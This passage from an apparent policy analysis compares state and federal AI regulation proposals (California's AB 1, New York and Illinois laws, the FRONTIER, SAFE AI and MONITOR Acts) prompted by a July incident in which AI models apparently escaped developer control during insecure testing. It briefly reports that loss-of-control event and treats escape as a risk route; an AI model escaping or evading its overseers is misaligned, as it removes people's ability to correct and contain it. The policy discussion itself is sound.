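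The suit illustrates the strengths and limits of liability. California could sue without a new law and without having to prove that a catastrophe was likely. But it sued one company, four months after the attack, and other developers won't know what the law requires of them until the case ends.

### A lower threshold and a shutdown power

In November, Newsom's administration sent the legislature dozens of recommendations, including independent testing of models, a way to shut them down in an emergency and limits on recursive self-improvement. Lost Coast Outpost notes that some of them, such as basic safety standards and a "kill switch", had been in SB 1047. Newsom maintains that his veto of that bill was right at the time. That is defensible for someone who wanted more evidence, since the evidence did get stronger, but California also lost two years in which it could have built up a workforce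 of auditors and inspectors.

The recommendations differ in how well they fit the July attack. Independent testers might have noticed that the test environment was insecure if they had been allowed to examine it. A kill switch would have helped only if someone had known that a system needed to be switched off. Limits on recursive self-improvement address a different danger and are hard to define.

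Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1 in early December. It would lower the law's threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, let a state agency shut down models in an emergency, and require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer.

The lower threshold has attracted the most attention, but on its own it would not have made the July attack reportable, because nobody was killed or injured. The separate duty to disclose such incidents would do that. The lower threshold would change the work developers do beforehand, by requiring them to look for ways a model could contribute to a single death, not just to a disaster. This is easier to test and much easier to justify with existing evidence. However, "catastrophic risk" in the law would no longer refer only to catastrophes, and developers might spend less time on the rare, enormous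 harms for which legislators wrote SB 53. The three routes of weapons, unsupervised crime and escape would limit this effect if they stay in the law.

The shutdown power raises harder questions because turning off a model that businesses depend on could do serious damage, and an agency would have to decide within hours on poor information. The power would also have no effect on a model whose weights anyone can download. Supporters can reply that officials already have similar powers over contaminated food and unsafe buildings. The bill can't move forward until the legislature returns in January.

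### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed their own versions of California's law. The American Enterprise Institute found that these also centre on disclosure, and The Next Web describes their requirements as stronger than California's. New York's penalties, for example, rise to $3 million for repeat violations, and developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, although the shorter deadline helps only with events that count as incidents.

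OpenAI supported both laws and calls the pattern "reverse federalism", in which compatible state laws gradually become a national standard. Calvin remarked that this sounds like normal federalism. States can try different rules and compare the results, which helps regulators who don't know what works, but the rules would burden developers if they started to conflict.

State legislators seem to doubt that their own laws are enough. In September, Wiener and colleagues from New York and Illinois called the July attack a "warning shot" and asked AI companies to agree on a safety pact among themselves, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

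### Proposals in Washington

Some opponents of SB 1047 always said that Congress should do the job. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who signed the 2024 letter against the bill, told Mission Local that they don't regret it, and Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate the kind of training he blames for the July attack. Congress has passed no such law. The White House has a voluntary Joint Commitment, and members of Congress have put forward three main proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared in early December:

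| Proposal | Place on the five steps | Most obvious weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment | Mildest, because it creates no legal duty | Companies can abandon it |
| FRONTIER Act | Assessment, with a government power to block dangerous models | No binding standard tells developers what is safe enough |
| SAFE AI Act | Assessment by government evaluators, with possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most of it would start after 18 months |
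| MONITOR Act | Prior approval | Approval comes before release, which may be after the danger has appeared |

The three congressional proposals would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

#### The Joint Commitment

Companies can adopt voluntary commitments without waiting for Congress and correct them when they turn out to be wrong, which is useful when the evidence changes quickly, but they can also drop them. KQED cites a review in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack, which shows that a company will sometimes slow down without a law. A Google DeepMind employee told Dixit that only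 the leading companies are able to do so, and doubted that xAI ever would.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Lori Trahan's bill sets no binding standards, which suits a regulator that doesn't yet know what to require. An agency could learn from each evaluation instead of writing detailed rules that go out of date.

Developers would have more trouble with it, because a company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model without knowing what result would lead the agency to block it. The agency would also have to justify each decision separately, and a court might ask for the kind of evidence that OSHA lacked in the Benzene case. If officials expected to lose in court, they might rarely use the power.

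#### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff's bill is the strictest of the four because it makes the developer resolve doubts about safety before release. The objections about delay, access for defenders and foreign rivals apply strongly to it.

Another weakness of the bill, which its supporters don't always acknowledge, is that permission to release a model doesn't control what happens while the developer is testing it. One of the models in the July attack had not been released, and a licence for the other would have covered its ordinary use, with the filters on. Unless the regulator made secure testing a condition of approval, OpenAI could have complied fully and still lost control of its models.

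#### The SAFE AI Act

This discussion draft, which has one Republican backer, addresses the July attack most directly. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might have seen the irregular activity in May. It would also make developers liable when their models do something unintended to a third party. Hugging Face would then have a clearer claim against OpenAI, and the public wouldn't have to rely on an attorney general applying an old nuisance law.

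Both ideas have limits. Evaluators who work inside a company for years may adopt its views, as resident inspectors in other industries have, and companies may worry about the security of their secrets. Liability for actual damage gives developers too little reason to worry about near misses. The July attack did limited damage, so the developer would owe little for it, even if the same failure could have cost a thousand times as much elsewhere.

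The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. That could give safety research time to catch up, but officials would need to measure capabilities well enough to enforce the limit, and METR finds that measuring them is getting harder.

The 18-month delay is perhaps the most serious practical problem. If the time horizons of AI models keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will handle tasks 32 times as long as they do now by the time most of the law takes effect. Evaluators would need that long to hire staff and set up tests, so the delay isn't unreasonable in itself. But Congress could bring some duties into force much sooner. Developers already know how to report a break-in within days, and they need no new science to keep hacking tests disconnected from the internet.
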